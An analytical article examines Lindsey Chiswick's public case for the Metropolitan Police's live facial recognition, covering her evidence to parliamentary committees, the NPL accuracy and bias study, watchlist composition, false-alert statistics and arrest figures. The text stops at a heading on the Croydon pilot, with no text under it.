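# Lindsey Chiswick and the Metropolitan Police's public case for live facial recognition

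## Who is Lindsey Chiswick, and what is she defending?

Lindsey Chiswick is in charge of live facial recognition at the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force. She also leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the work of British forces. Live facial recognition (LFR) uses cameras to check people's faces, as they walk past, against a list of people the police are looking for. The Met began trialling it in 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020. Privacy campaigners have opposed it from the start, and Chiswick has done much of the work of answering them.

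Chiswick became Director of Intelligence in September 2018, according to the chair who introduced her at a hearing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment that upheld the Met's live facial recognition (LFR) policy, states that she took over LFR from a deputy assistant commissioner in November 2019 and became Director of Performance and Insight in November 2024. She kept responsibility for LFR when she changed jobs.

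Her main public statements, in order:

- **24 May 2023:** evidence to the Commons committee as Director of Intelligence, beside Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the measurement institute that had just tested the Met's system.
- **12 December 2023:** evidence in the same post for the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Live facial recognition* (2023).
- **July 2024:** an interview with Policing Insight. In the account given by Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, she argued that LFR works better than people realise.
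- **26 September 2024:** an article of her own as national lead. Chiswick (2024), in *We've got the potential to seriously enhance public safety through technology*, called facial recognition "a game changer for police".
- **July 2025:** an interview in which she said it "would be madness" for officers not to keep pace with technology. The report, *Facial scanning reduces crime at a low cost, Met says* (2025), still gave her old title, eight months out of date.
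- **October 2025 onwards:** a second witness statement to the High Court, filed on 10 October, and then a third, replying to evidence that the claimants filed on 21 November.
- **May 2026:** a statement on a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, she called LFR a "powerful tool".
- **22 May 2026:** remarks made at a deployment in central London and published in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). She was then still both the Met's lead and the national lead.

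Chiswick told the Lords committee that, in her national role, she ran a strategic board and working groups where forces new to LFR could get advice on buying it, testing it and assessing its impact. At that point only the Met and South Wales Police had LFR of their own. She was therefore arguing for LFR nationally while running it at the Met, one of the two forces whose experience supplied the evidence.

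### One deployment, step by step

A deployment is one authorised use of LFR at a given place and time. Before it starts, staff load its watchlist, a set of images of people being sought. Most of the images are custody photographs. Chiswick told MPs in 2023 that a watchlist usually held 8,000 or 9,000 images, while Reuters put it at about 17,000 people in 2026. The software creates a biometric template from each image, which is a set of numbers that represents the face.

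The cameras then film what the Met's policy calls the Zone of Recognition, a patch of street, generally smaller than the camera's full view, where they can capture faces reliably. The software makes a template for each face that passes through and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system raises an alert if a score passes a threshold that the police set in advance. Otherwise, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once, and the operator watching the footage sees only a blurred face. Holgate and Farbey took this account from the policy, and neither side in the case disputed it. Chiswick said the Met also keeps a "blue list" of its own staff, who walk past the cameras about every 40 minutes to check that the equipment is working.

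Paul Roberts of NEC Software Solutions, part of the company that supplies the algorithm, told the Lords committee that the screen in the van shows the camera image, the watchlist image and the similarity score. Officers on the street see the same on a device like a smartphone, from which they can judge whether the match is marginal or strong. Other facial recognition products come with tools for measuring features, but Roberts said there was no time for them here, because the person soon disappears into the crowd. The human check that Chiswick often invokes is therefore a quick comparison of two pictures by someone who already knows that the software has matched them.

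The officer then decides whether to stop the person. "They are not compelled to make the stop," Chiswick told MPs. The policy that the Met adopted in September 2024 also forbids treating a stop as the automatic result of an alert, but it sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person once they have assessed the images. In that conversation, the officer asks who the person is and may check the answer, for instance with a fingerprint. Under the policy, officers are not to treat an alert by itself as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention.

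Reuters watched this happen in Victoria, central London, on a Monday in May 2026. Within an hour the system raised an alert, and officers questioned a man briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court restrictions on him and that there was no warrant for his arrest. A second alert came half an hour later. Two officers stopped a man in a grey hoodie, handcuffed him and waited with him for a van to take him into custody.

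The algorithm comes from the Japanese technology company NEC. Chiswick told the Lords committee that the Met looked at five suppliers in 2016 and 2017, weighing their rankings in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and running small trials of its own with police officers in Hendon, north London. She has also stressed that the system is closed: the cameras feed computers in the van, with no link to other police databases, and the software does not learn from the faces that pass. When MPs asked what the artificial intelligence does, she said it takes a set of measurements of each face. Mansfield explained more exactly that the AI works out which features are best for telling faces apart, rather than engineers deciding in advance what to measure.

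### The other two kinds of police facial recognition

LFR scans the faces in a crowd. Retrospective facial recognition is used after an incident, when police take an image of an unknown person, from CCTV or a witness's phone, and search for that face in a police image database. In the third kind, officer-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a phone and gets a comparison on the spot.

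In May 2023 Chiswick told MPs that the Met used only the first two, and relied on a national database for retrospective searches. The Met now describes its own retrospective system, which so far searches only part of its custody images, and a six-month trial of the handheld kind, which it calls "operator-initiated". Big Brother Watch (2026), the civil liberties group that took the Met to court over LFR, said the trial involved 100 officers and objected that it permits face scans without consent.

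Chiswick accepted, when the committee's chair put it to her, that all three compare a face with a list of known people and none predicts who might commit a crime. LFR differs in whose faces it compares. An officer using a phone has already picked someone out, and a retrospective search concerns a person in a particular piece of footage, but nearly everyone whose face LFR processes is of no interest to the police. The Court of Appeal gave weight to this fact in *Bridges*, its 2020 ruling on LFR in South Wales, and most of the argument about Chiswick's position relates to it.

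### An officer with a very good memory

Chiswick likes to explain LFR by comparing it with an officer looking for wanted people. She first did this when an MP asked whether AI might remove some of the bias of human officers. She described an officer at Waterloo station trying to remember ten photographs from a briefing, scanning the crowd and going on instinct, and suggested that LFR removes the instinct. By December 2023 her point was about memory rather than bias. She told the Lords committee that no officer could remember 100 photographs from a morning briefing, and that all the technology does is improve the chances of "plucking that face out of a crowd". After the alert comes "normal policing", in which an officer looks, decides, walks over and talks.

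This is a fair description of the system's output. The software flags possible matches with people the police have already listed, and a person has to act on them. But the description omits that the system, unlike an officer watching a station concourse, makes a biometric template of every commuter. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* declined to treat LFR as simply analogous to police photography or CCTV, partly because it automatically processes sensitive data about a large number of people. Chiswick had made much the same distinction herself when an MP asked why the police should not link up cameras to find one dangerous suspect, as they do with number plates. She replied that a face is "a biometric, which brings with it additional sensitivities".

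Stephen Metcalfe, another member of the Commons committee, liked the comparison and pushed it further than she wanted to go. He asked whether the system was doing anything more than a well-trained, observant officer at a good vantage point. "An officer would never be able to do what that kit does," Chiswick said, and agreed that the difference was one of scale. Metcalfe then asked whether it was doing anything more than a "superhuman officer" would. "No, it's not," she said, though no real officer could remember 10,000 faces.

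Metcalfe asked why, if an officer with a perfect memory could approach anyone the Met wanted to speak to, the force did not put all of those people on every watchlist. Chiswick answered that each deployment needed a reason for including people, and some likelihood that they would be nearby. She would not add someone from Newcastle to the watchlist for a deployment in Camden. He asked whether a longer list would reduce accuracy. "No, not at all," she said; the technology could deal with it, and the constraint was the law after *Bridges*. He asked whether such rulings were a "sticking plaster" to placate opponents, and she rejected the idea. Finally, he asked whether LFR across a whole city would be more of a threat than an officer is. She said that she did not believe so, but added that the police needed public consent.

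Metcalfe was friendly, but his questions exposed a problem with the comparison that her critics could use too. If LFR is only an officer with a better memory, it is hard to see why it should need special limits on whom it looks for, since nobody asks officers to forget a suspect's face at the end of a shift. Chiswick does want those limits, but her reasons for them (necessity, proportionality and the sensitivity of biometric data) don't follow from the comparison.

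### The objection from scale

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, appeared alongside Chiswick at the Lords hearing. She said the Met had scanned 144,000 faces in 2022 and called this a prima facie violation of the privacy of everyone scanned. Chiswick replied that each scan is "fleeting and instantaneous", that the system destroys the image of anyone who does not match, and that staff in the van cannot make out the faces. Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the hearing, asked whether the scale of an operation affected its proportionality. Chiswick said that London has a lot of wanted people, that surveys showed 60 to 80 per cent of the public in support, and that she was content to have her own face scanned briefly.

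Yeung did not accept that brevity settles the matter. Later in the session she compared that argument to the excuse "I only saw you naked very briefly". In her closing remarks she objected more broadly that LFR, because it operates at scale, can change "the default political and constitutional culture" in which people move about lawfully in public. She added that being singled out by a police officer in the street carries a stigma, however short the encounter.

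The hearing ended before Chiswick could respond to that, and her earlier reply does not really answer it. She was measuring the very small effect on each passer-by, while Yeung was talking about a condition that everyone shares. People who expect police cameras to check their faces may act differently or stay away, and fast deletion does not prevent that. English courts have so far leaned towards Chiswick's approach. The Court of Appeal in *Bridges* found the effect on an ordinary passer-by negligible and held that it did not become weightier because many others were affected too. Holgate and Farbey sum this up as a matter of "judgment not multiplication". Still, the lower court in that case had held that even near-instant processing interferes with the right to private life, so a "fleeting" scan is still an intrusion, though a smaller one. *Bridges* also concerned one man's complaint about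 two deployments, which is much narrower than the cumulative change Yeung had in mind.

Chiswick told Reuters that the Met scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, over twenty times Yeung's figure for 2022. Her practical reassurance is also partly out of date. When the Lords committee asked about searching across London through existing cameras, she said that most are mounted too high to catch a face well and that an officer must be on hand to respond to each match: "It simply does not work as a set-up." From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met ran LFR in Croydon from cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture, and in June 2026 it set out plans for the West End in the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. The Croydon cameras were far from a city-wide search, since they ran only during set operations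 with officers involved. But the Met could solve the problem of camera angles by putting up its own cameras, so only the need for officers nearby and the law remain from her answer.

She has not changed her reply on privacy. In Victoria in May 2026 she described a scan as "a very, very fleeting engagement of two biometric templates", after which the system permanently destroys the data.

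## How accurate is the system, and does it treat groups equally?

Chiswick's case also depends on LFR rarely picking out the wrong person. She told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in December 2023 that the system was "extraordinarily accurate" and that the Met knew how to operate it "in a non-biased way". Her evidence is the Met's own counts of false alerts and a study it commissioned from the NPL.

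### The NPL study

Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) tested NeoFace V4, the version of NEC's software that the Met and South Wales Police were then using. He needed people whose identities he knew, since nobody can tell whether software has missed a stranger in a crowd. His team recruited 405 people through agencies for acting extras and from the police cadets. In July and August 2022, the recruits walked past the cameras repeatedly at five real deployments, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each recruit's badge after every walk and logged about 4,000 walks.

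The team saved the video and later ran it through the software against its own lists, because the recruits were not on the real watchlists. One list held 178,000 custody images of other people, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white faces. Any match between a recruit and that list was an error. The team used these errors to calculate the false positive identification rate, the share of people not on the watchlist whom the system wrongly matches to it. The team then added the recruits' own photographs to measure the true positive identification rate, the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises as they pass.

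The list was about 20 times longer than any the police had used on the street, because an ordinary list would have produced too few errors to analyse. At a threshold of 0.6, NEC's default, 12 of the 4,000 walks produced a false match, or 0.3 per cent. Mansfield then scaled this rate down for shorter watchlists, since fewer comparisons produce roughly proportionally fewer false matches. A watchlist of 10,000 images, which was close to the Met's usual size, is 17.8 times shorter than the test list, so the rate falls to 0.017 per cent, or 1 in 6,000. For 1,000 images it is 0.002 per cent, or 1 in 60,000. The software recognised recruits on 89 per cent of their walks. An earlier version had a recognition rate of about 72 per cent, with a false match for roughly one person in 1,000, on watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images.

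Mansfield's results vary a good deal with the threshold:

| Threshold | Recruits recognised | False matches per walk (178,000 images) | Expected rate (10,000 images) | People falsely matched: Asian / Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 4 / 3 / 0 |
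| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The headline figure of 89 per cent comes from a run in which the team relaxed the settings that determine which faces are clear enough to compare. On the original settings, recognition fell from 85 per cent at a threshold of 0.60 to 79 per cent at 0.64. The higher threshold prevents some false alerts, but the system misses about six more of every hundred people police are looking for who walk past.

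Yeung warned the Lords committee that matching software can do much better in a laboratory than in the real world. Mansfield partly addressed that objection by using street footage, though his test conditions still favoured the software. All five days were bright and sunny. The team photographed the recruits within a day or two of their walks, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. It also asked them not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Crowding alone reduced recognition from 91 per cent when the street was quieter to 85 per cent when it was busier. However, compression of the saved video may have made recognition harder. Mansfield also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had tested the algorithm "as a black box", measuring its results without auditing how NEC developed it or knowing which faces NEC had trained it on.

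### One version of one product

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, gave evidence to MPs straight after Chiswick and Mansfield. He called the study "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", configured in one particular way, and said its results could not be generalised to other products, later versions or worse conditions. He was a little unfair about the configuration, since Mansfield had tried five thresholds, but he was right about the rest. Chiswick has similarly cautioned the Lords that her figures concerned one algorithm, and that there was "a real mixture of good and bad out there".

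Later tests support this. In Mansfield's study, NeoFace had ranked the right person first in every retrospective search. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) then tested a different product, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, which runs retrospective searches on the Police National Database. When the results came out in December 2025, the government acknowledged that the test had found bias, said that police training and procedures protected the public from it, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The laboratory also reported on an Idemia algorithm intended for a new Home Office matching service (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) and, in March 2026, on Corsight's Apollo 4, a live system that competes with NEC's (National Physical Laboratory, 2026).

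All three tests reused the material that Mansfield's team collected in 2022. That makes it easier to compare products, but it means none of the tests can show what happens when a watchlist photograph is ten years old.

### What "no significant difference" means

In her second witness statement to the High Court, Chiswick described the NPL study as showing no statistically significant differences by gender or race in recognition or in false matches. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, recorded that the claimants did not challenge this description and that nobody had referred the court to the text of the study. Their judgment is therefore not an independent finding that the system treats groups equally.

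The description is accurate for thresholds of 0.6 and above. But at 0.56, 22 of the 33 people the software falsely matched were Black, although Black recruits made 29 per cent of the walks. Mansfield found that imbalance statistically significant. His watchlist held equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, so its makeup cannot explain the imbalance. He told MPs that at low thresholds "the system starts showing a bias against black males and females combined", and that he believed the Met did not use such settings. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser was also more careful than Chiswick's witness statement, saying only that the differences are not significant at some settings.

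Even at those settings, "not significant" means only that chance could plausibly have produced the difference, and when there are very few errors, chance can explain almost any difference. In the run behind the 1 in 6,000 figure, NeoFace falsely matched seven people at 0.6. If a coin loaded to land heads 70 per cent of the time is tossed seven times, a standard test will fail to detect the loading more than nine times in ten. Yet one of Mansfield's criteria counted a system as "equitable" if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so a small number of errors made it easier to pass. He acknowledged this limitation when he told MPs that "you could never show that there is no bias."

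Of the seven people, four were Asian, three were Black and none was white, although white recruits had made 45 per cent of the walks. If every walk had carried the same risk, the chance that none of the seven would be white would have been 0.55 to the power of seven, or about 1.5 per cent. This rough calculation exaggerates the evidence for bias because it uses a comparison chosen after the result was known, but the result still hardly suggests equal risk.

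Mansfield's own estimates by group show the same pattern. For a typical Met watchlist at a threshold of 0.6, he put the risk of a false match at about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women. For Asian women and for white people of both sexes, it was below 1 in 10,000. The familiar figure of 1 in 6,000 is an average across groups.

Recognition rates varied less. The software recognised Black women on 83 per cent of their walks and everyone else on about 90 per cent, a gap that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). It did significantly worse with people under 21, but most of them were cadets who came on the most crowded day, when taller people often hid shorter ones from the camera.

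Campaigners have overstated the study's findings too. Big Brother Watch (2023) said it confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could use settings to mitigate. That claim is fair for race at low thresholds but not for sex, since the 33 people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56 were 16 women and 17 men, and the difference in recognition between the sexes was not significant.

### The thresholds the Met has used

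According to Holgate and Farbey, the Met set the threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024. It used 0.62 from 11 to 23 July 2024 and has used 0.64 since 25 July. The threshold was still 0.6 in February 2024, when the system mistook Shaun Thompson, later one of the claimants, for his brother. On this evidence, the Met has never operated in the range where Mansfield found significant bias.

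In her July 2024 interview, as Biometric Update summarised it, Chiswick suggested that police could lower the threshold in an emergency, such as an ongoing terrorist attack, to improve the chance of a match. No law or formal policy then required a particular threshold. The NPL study supports her reasoning, since recognition rose to 94 per cent at a threshold of 0.56. But two-thirds of the people falsely matched at that setting were Black, and officers would be acting on those alerts in a crisis. Marion Oswald, a legal academic who gave evidence alongside Birtwistle, told MPs that it is very difficult for officers to decide what to do with a match unless they understand the system's settings and the errors that come with them.

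### Where the 81 per cent came from

At the Commons hearing in May 2023, the MP Dawn Butler asked Chiswick whether it was correct that 81 per cent of the people LFR flagged were innocent. Chiswick said, "I don't recognise those figures", but added that they "keep popping up".

For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Fussey and Murray observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, starting in June 2018. The system produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the people in the other 26 cases, but lost four of them in the crowd. The system had correctly identified eight of the 22 people they stopped and misidentified the other 14.

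Eight of the system's 42 matches (19 per cent) were confirmed as correct. In *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police were innocent*, written for ABC News, Davies (2019) described the other 81 per cent as innocent, but identity checks had cleared only 14 people. The 16 whom officers dismissed were probably the wrong people too, and nobody knows whether the four who got away were correctly matched. Even counting only the people officers stopped, the system was wrong 64 per cent of the time.

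The Met rejected the finding in 2019 and cited a far lower error rate, as Verdict reported. Both figures could be correct, because Fussey and Murray divided the errors by the number of alerts, while the Met prefers to divide by the number of faces. The older software had a false alert rate of one per 1,000 faces and a recognition rate of 72 per cent. If 10,000 people walk past, three of them on the watchlist, it will raise about ten false alerts and two true ones. The false alerts then amount to 0.1 per cent of the faces but 83 per cent of the alerts. The rate per face is a passer-by's chance of triggering a false alert, whereas an officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert, which depends heavily on how many wanted people walk by.

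Chiswick could have replied that Butler was applying an old figure to newer software. Instead she cited the Met's six deployments so far in 2023, which had produced four true alerts and no false ones. Four alerts are very weak evidence about the rate per alert, because even if half of all alerts were false, four in a row would be true one time in 16. The rate per face was a much better argument for her. Computer Weekly's *Met Police director of intelligence defends facial recognition* reported that those deployments scanned about 84,600 faces. At the NPL rate, that many scans would be expected to produce 14 false alerts, and there were none.

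South West Londoner calculated from the Met's deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The 81 per cent figure is therefore far too high for the present system.

### Twelve false alerts instead of 500

Chiswick often compares the Met's results with the NPL's prediction. In Policing Insight's *Lindsey Chiswick*, she said research had suggested a false alert rate of 1 in 6,000, and "I'm seeing nothing like that". At the predicted rate, 3 million faces would produce 500 false alerts. The Metropolitan Police reported 12 for 2025, from more than 3 million faces, or about 1 in 250,000. Longer watchlists raise the predicted number. It would be nearer 850 if the watchlists were already as long as the 17,000 that Reuters reported in 2026.

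Most of this gap arises because the prediction of 1 in 6,000 is for a threshold of 0.6, and the Met was using 0.64. Mansfield saw no false matches at 0.64, so he could conclude only that the rate for 10,000 images was below 0.004 per cent. For 3 million faces, that means fewer than about 120 false alerts. The 2025 figure of 12 is well below that limit, so it is not evidence that the system has outperformed the study.

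But the threshold cannot explain the earlier results, which give Chiswick's argument some support. In 2023, with the threshold still at 0.6, the Met had no false alerts where the study predicted 14, and by that December Chiswick could report only two in 19 deployments. Holgate and Farbey give a rate of one false alert per 33,435 faces from January to 10 September 2024, and the threshold was 0.6 for most of that period.

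Several things might explain it. The estimate of 1 in 6,000 rests on seven people, so a few unusually confusable faces could have pushed it up. In the tests with still photographs, one recruit matched five different strangers at scores above 0.6, and Mansfield could not work out why. The recruits also included many Black and Asian people by design, and all seven came from those groups, so a crowd with a different mix would produce a different rate. The counting may also matter, because Mansfield knew who each recruit was, while the police can confirm that an alert was false only if they identify the person or judge the pictures by eye. If the person disappears into the crowd first, it may remain unclear whether the alert was false.

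The Met reports 12 false alerts for the whole of 2025, but Holgate and Farbey count 12 by 10 October. If both are right, the system made no false alerts in the last 12 weeks of the year. That is possible, since it also made none among 453 alerts in the last months of 2024.

None of these figures measures how often the system misses people on the watchlist, and Chiswick is referring to false alerts when she calls it extraordinarily accurate. When someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert, the police have no way of knowing. The "blue list" checks are a poor substitute for that information, because they use colleagues who know they are testing the equipment rather than wanted people with old custody photographs. The best available estimate is still Mansfield's, which is that the system misses about one in five sought people at the Met's current threshold.

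### Eight out of ten

In October 2025 the Met published a review of its deployments from September 2024 to September 2025. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that the system had raised false alerts about ten people, eight of whom were Black. Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the others for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. The Met said the figure of eight came from "a very small sample size", that any imbalance was not statistically significant, and that it would keep the matter under review. Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing".

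Ten false alerts is a small sample, but whether eight out of ten is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, and that figure isn't in the reply quoted by the BBC. Research by Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, provides a rough guide. She found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with larger Black populations than average. Of the places she named, Thornton Heath had the highest share, at 40 per cent. If 40 per cent of everyone scanned had been Black, and everyone had been equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance of eight or more Black people among the ten would be about 1.2 per cent. The result would be significant on a standard test unless the share scanned was about 45 per cent or higher. The Met may have made some other comparison, but on this one its statement looks wrong.

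The imbalance may not come entirely from the software. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies, explains that heavier policing of a group puts more of its members into police image collections, which raises their chance of a false match. Black passers-by are also more likely to resemble someone on a watchlist if it contains many Black faces. Chiswick told MPs that the Met keeps no demographic breakdown of its watchlists, so the force cannot easily tell how much of the imbalance comes from the list and how much from the algorithm.

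Chiswick's strongest argument is that ten false alerts in more than 3 million faces is a very low number, including for Black Londoners. But when the review came out, she said that the Met wanted to demonstrate it was using LFR "fairly and without bias", which is a different claim. The NPL study could not show this at the Met's current threshold, because its 4,000 walks were too few to produce any errors there. In the larger sample of 3 million faces, most of the false alerts involved Black people.

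## Whom do the police look for, and what has the technology achieved?

Nearly every alert is now correct, so LFR's effect on people in London depends mainly on whose faces the Met loads into it. Chiswick told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in May 2023 that each watchlist is "bespoke". Staff start from the reason for deploying in a particular place and choose the types of crime that matter there. They then add images of people wanted for those crimes, or on court warrants, who are likely to be nearby. A superintendent approves the list, an engineer uploads it, and the Met deletes it within 24 hours. The list for the King's coronation that month held just over 10,000 images, a little more than the usual 8,000 or 9,000.

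The lists have since roughly doubled in size. Holgate and Farbey report that the Equality and Human Rights Commission found an average of 15,537 images per list across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. On average, the cameras picked out 0.06 per cent of the people listed, or about nine per deployment. Most lists in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment, hold between 17,000 and 18,500 images.

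The log also casts doubt on how closely the lists are tailored to each area. On 6 January 2026 the Met used 16,843 images in Ilford and 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of London. On 3 February it used 17,113 in Acton and 17,112 in Peckham. If local suspects made up much of each list, the totals should vary more from borough to borough. Most likely, the Met compiles a new list each time but fills most of it with the same people, who are wanted across London. That would be somewhat at odds with Chiswick's assurance to MPs that each person on a list must have some likelihood of being in the area.

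### Dawn Butler's request

Butler asked Chiswick for a demographic breakdown of the watchlist, and Chiswick said there wasn't one. She explained that the Met selects crime types rather than named individuals, so it does not consider the demographic balance. The Met also deletes each list after use, and she said it could not lawfully keep the data just to analyse it, because that would serve no policing purpose. Butler asked her to imagine a list that was 90 per cent women. Chiswick replied that the Met would never put together a list that was 90 per cent any one group, and Butler asked how she knew that if the Met did not measure it.

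A list of people wanted for robbery, rape and violence may well be close to 90 per cent male because of who gets arrested for those crimes, even if nobody at the Met intends that result. Selecting people by crime type rules out an officer singling out a group, but the list still reproduces any imbalance in the police records it is drawn from. Butler was concerned that those records reflect stop and search, which is used disproportionately on young Black men.

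Deletion is not much of an obstacle either, because the Met could count the list by sex and ethnicity before deleting it, just as it already counts the images and publishes the total. Mansfield's test list had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, so someone was able to sort custody images by ethnicity. As for the lack of a policing purpose, Chiswick told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee seven months later that the police have a continuing equality duty. Checking the sex and ethnicity of the people on the lists seems an obvious part of that duty.

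In response to a 2024 freedom of information request, the Metropolitan Police also refused to say how many people were on its lists for each reason, saying this might help wanted people avoid detection. It held no ethnicity figures for the people it scanned or matched, since the software does not classify people by ethnicity. But officers could record the ethnicity of people they stopped, and by October 2025 the Met could say that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Chiswick's reasons explain how the Met chooses its lists, but not who is most likely to be stopped, either because they are on a list or because they resemble someone who is.

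### What counts as a serious crime?

At the Lords hearing, Yeung said that the Met's scanning in 2022 had led to eight arrests, none for serious crimes and many for shoplifting or minor drug offences. The watchlist for one deployment at Oxford Circus had held 9,700 images. She wanted to know how the police had justified including each image as lawful, necessary and proportionate.

Chiswick replied that some people on that list were prolific shoplifters whom the shops were desperate to catch, and others were murderers and rapists. Yeung objected that the Met had officially said its lists contained only people wanted for serious crimes. Chiswick did not recall the statement, but argued that seriousness depends on the place. She said that for an Oxford Street retailer facing constant theft and threats to staff, "that is also serious criminality".

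She has a point about shop workers, who suffer from these offences far more than the word "shoplifting" suggests. But in May she had told MPs that the technology finds people wanted "usually for very serious crimes", and few MPs would have taken that to include shoplifters. The change matters because the seriousness of the crimes is a large part of the case for scanning everyone else. If each area can decide what counts as serious, that requirement no longer does much to limit whom the police look for.

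Yeung was also troubled that the police put categories of people on the list without assessing each person. Chiswick had cited the same practice to reassure Butler that officers were not pursuing individuals. Both descriptions are accurate. Listing people by category makes it harder for an officer to target someone out of malice, but it also means that nobody may have asked whether a particular person's offence justifies including them.

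The policy of September 2024 is clearer than Chiswick was. For a crime hotspot, a small area with a high or fast-rising crime rate, the Met may list:

- people the local command suspects of a type of offence common at that hotspot, which may be theft, drugs, criminal damage or immigration offences as well as violence;
- people the Met suspects of a serious crime;
- people wanted by the courts;
- people under certain court orders, if breaching the order could lead to arrest;
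- offenders under restrictions that police and other agencies manage jointly to protect the public.

Only the second of these categories requires the crime to be serious. A court warrant is enough, whatever the original offence. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reported that 549 of the 962 people arrested in the year to September 2025 were wanted by the courts. Chiswick told the Lords about seven "significant" arrests from a night in Croydon, including those of a suspect in a rape and burglary case and someone who had failed to appear for a road traffic offence.

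The police also use the cameras to find people under court orders, who may not be wanted, and check that they are keeping to their conditions. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* reports that 21 per cent of these checks find a breach. One check produced Chiswick's most persuasive example. In January 2025 the cameras in Denmark Hill, south London, recognised David Cheneler, a registered sex offender, who was with a six-year-old girl. A court order banned him from being alone with young children, and he was later jailed for two years. He wasn't wanted, so a search limited to wanted people would have missed him. Chiswick pointed out that the girl's mother knew nothing of his past and that officers would probably not have noticed anything amiss.

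The Met may also list missing people, vulnerable people who need help, and victims of serious crime if it has specific intelligence that they are likely to be in the area. Listing a victim must also be necessary for an investigation or for the victim's safety. The College of Policing's national categories are broader and include witnesses and associates of people on the list. The Met's policy also allows deployments at places where missing people are likely to be, using a list of everyone the Met is trying to find. In July 2025 Chiswick said there was "provision" to search for missing children but that the Met had not yet done so. Every deployment in the log from January to August 2026 was for a crime hotspot or a public event.

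### From two arrests to more than 1,700

By May 2023 the Met had made two arrests from six deployments that year. Graham Stringer, an MP on the Commons committee, asked Chiswick that month whether she could show that arrests and convictions had increased against a baseline. She said that this was not really the point: "It is not a tool for mass arrests". She called the technology a precise way of finding people who would otherwise still be at large, and mentioned deterrence and the warm reaction of shopkeepers in Camden. She said the Met was doing more work on how to measure the benefits.

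Two years later she was leading with the number of arrests. In the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, she cited more than 1,000 arrests since January 2024 and said technology helped the force be more precise when "money is tight". By January 2026, in the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, she cited "more than 1,700 dangerous offenders taken off London's streets".

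Some of this growth comes from using LFR much more often, but the yield has also improved:

| Period | Arrests | Faces scanned | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 144,000 | 18,000 |
| January to May 2023 | 2 | 84,600 | 42,300 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 962 | over 3 million | at least 3,100 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 173 | over 470,000 | about 2,700 |

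Early arrests were very few, but the rise from one arrest per 18,000 faces to one per 3,100 is too large to be luck. Longer watchlists explain part of it. Better software, better choices of location and changes in who goes on the lists may explain the rest, but the totals do not separate their effects.

"Dangerous offenders" is too strong a term for some of the people arrested. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests involved violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). But the Met's examples include Darren Dubarry, who was wanted for theft and was carrying stolen designer clothes when officers stopped him. He received a £120 fine.

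About three-quarters of those arrested are later charged or cautioned. *MPS makes more than 500 arrests this year using LFR technology* (Jacques, 2024) reports 406 of 540, and by July 2025 the figure was 773 of 1,035. This is reasonable evidence that officers are not making arrests on flimsy grounds. It is weaker evidence of what LFR added, because many people wanted by the courts would already have been charged when LFR identified them. The Met's announcements give sentences for selected cases but not the total number of convictions, which Stringer had asked about in 2023.

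Arrest totals also don't show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. One woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted for more than 20 years, and it's hard to believe the police were about to find her by other means. But someone who missed a court date last month might have been caught within weeks without LFR. It would be useful to compare how long each person had been wanted with how long the police usually take to find similar people without the technology.

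### The Croydon pilot

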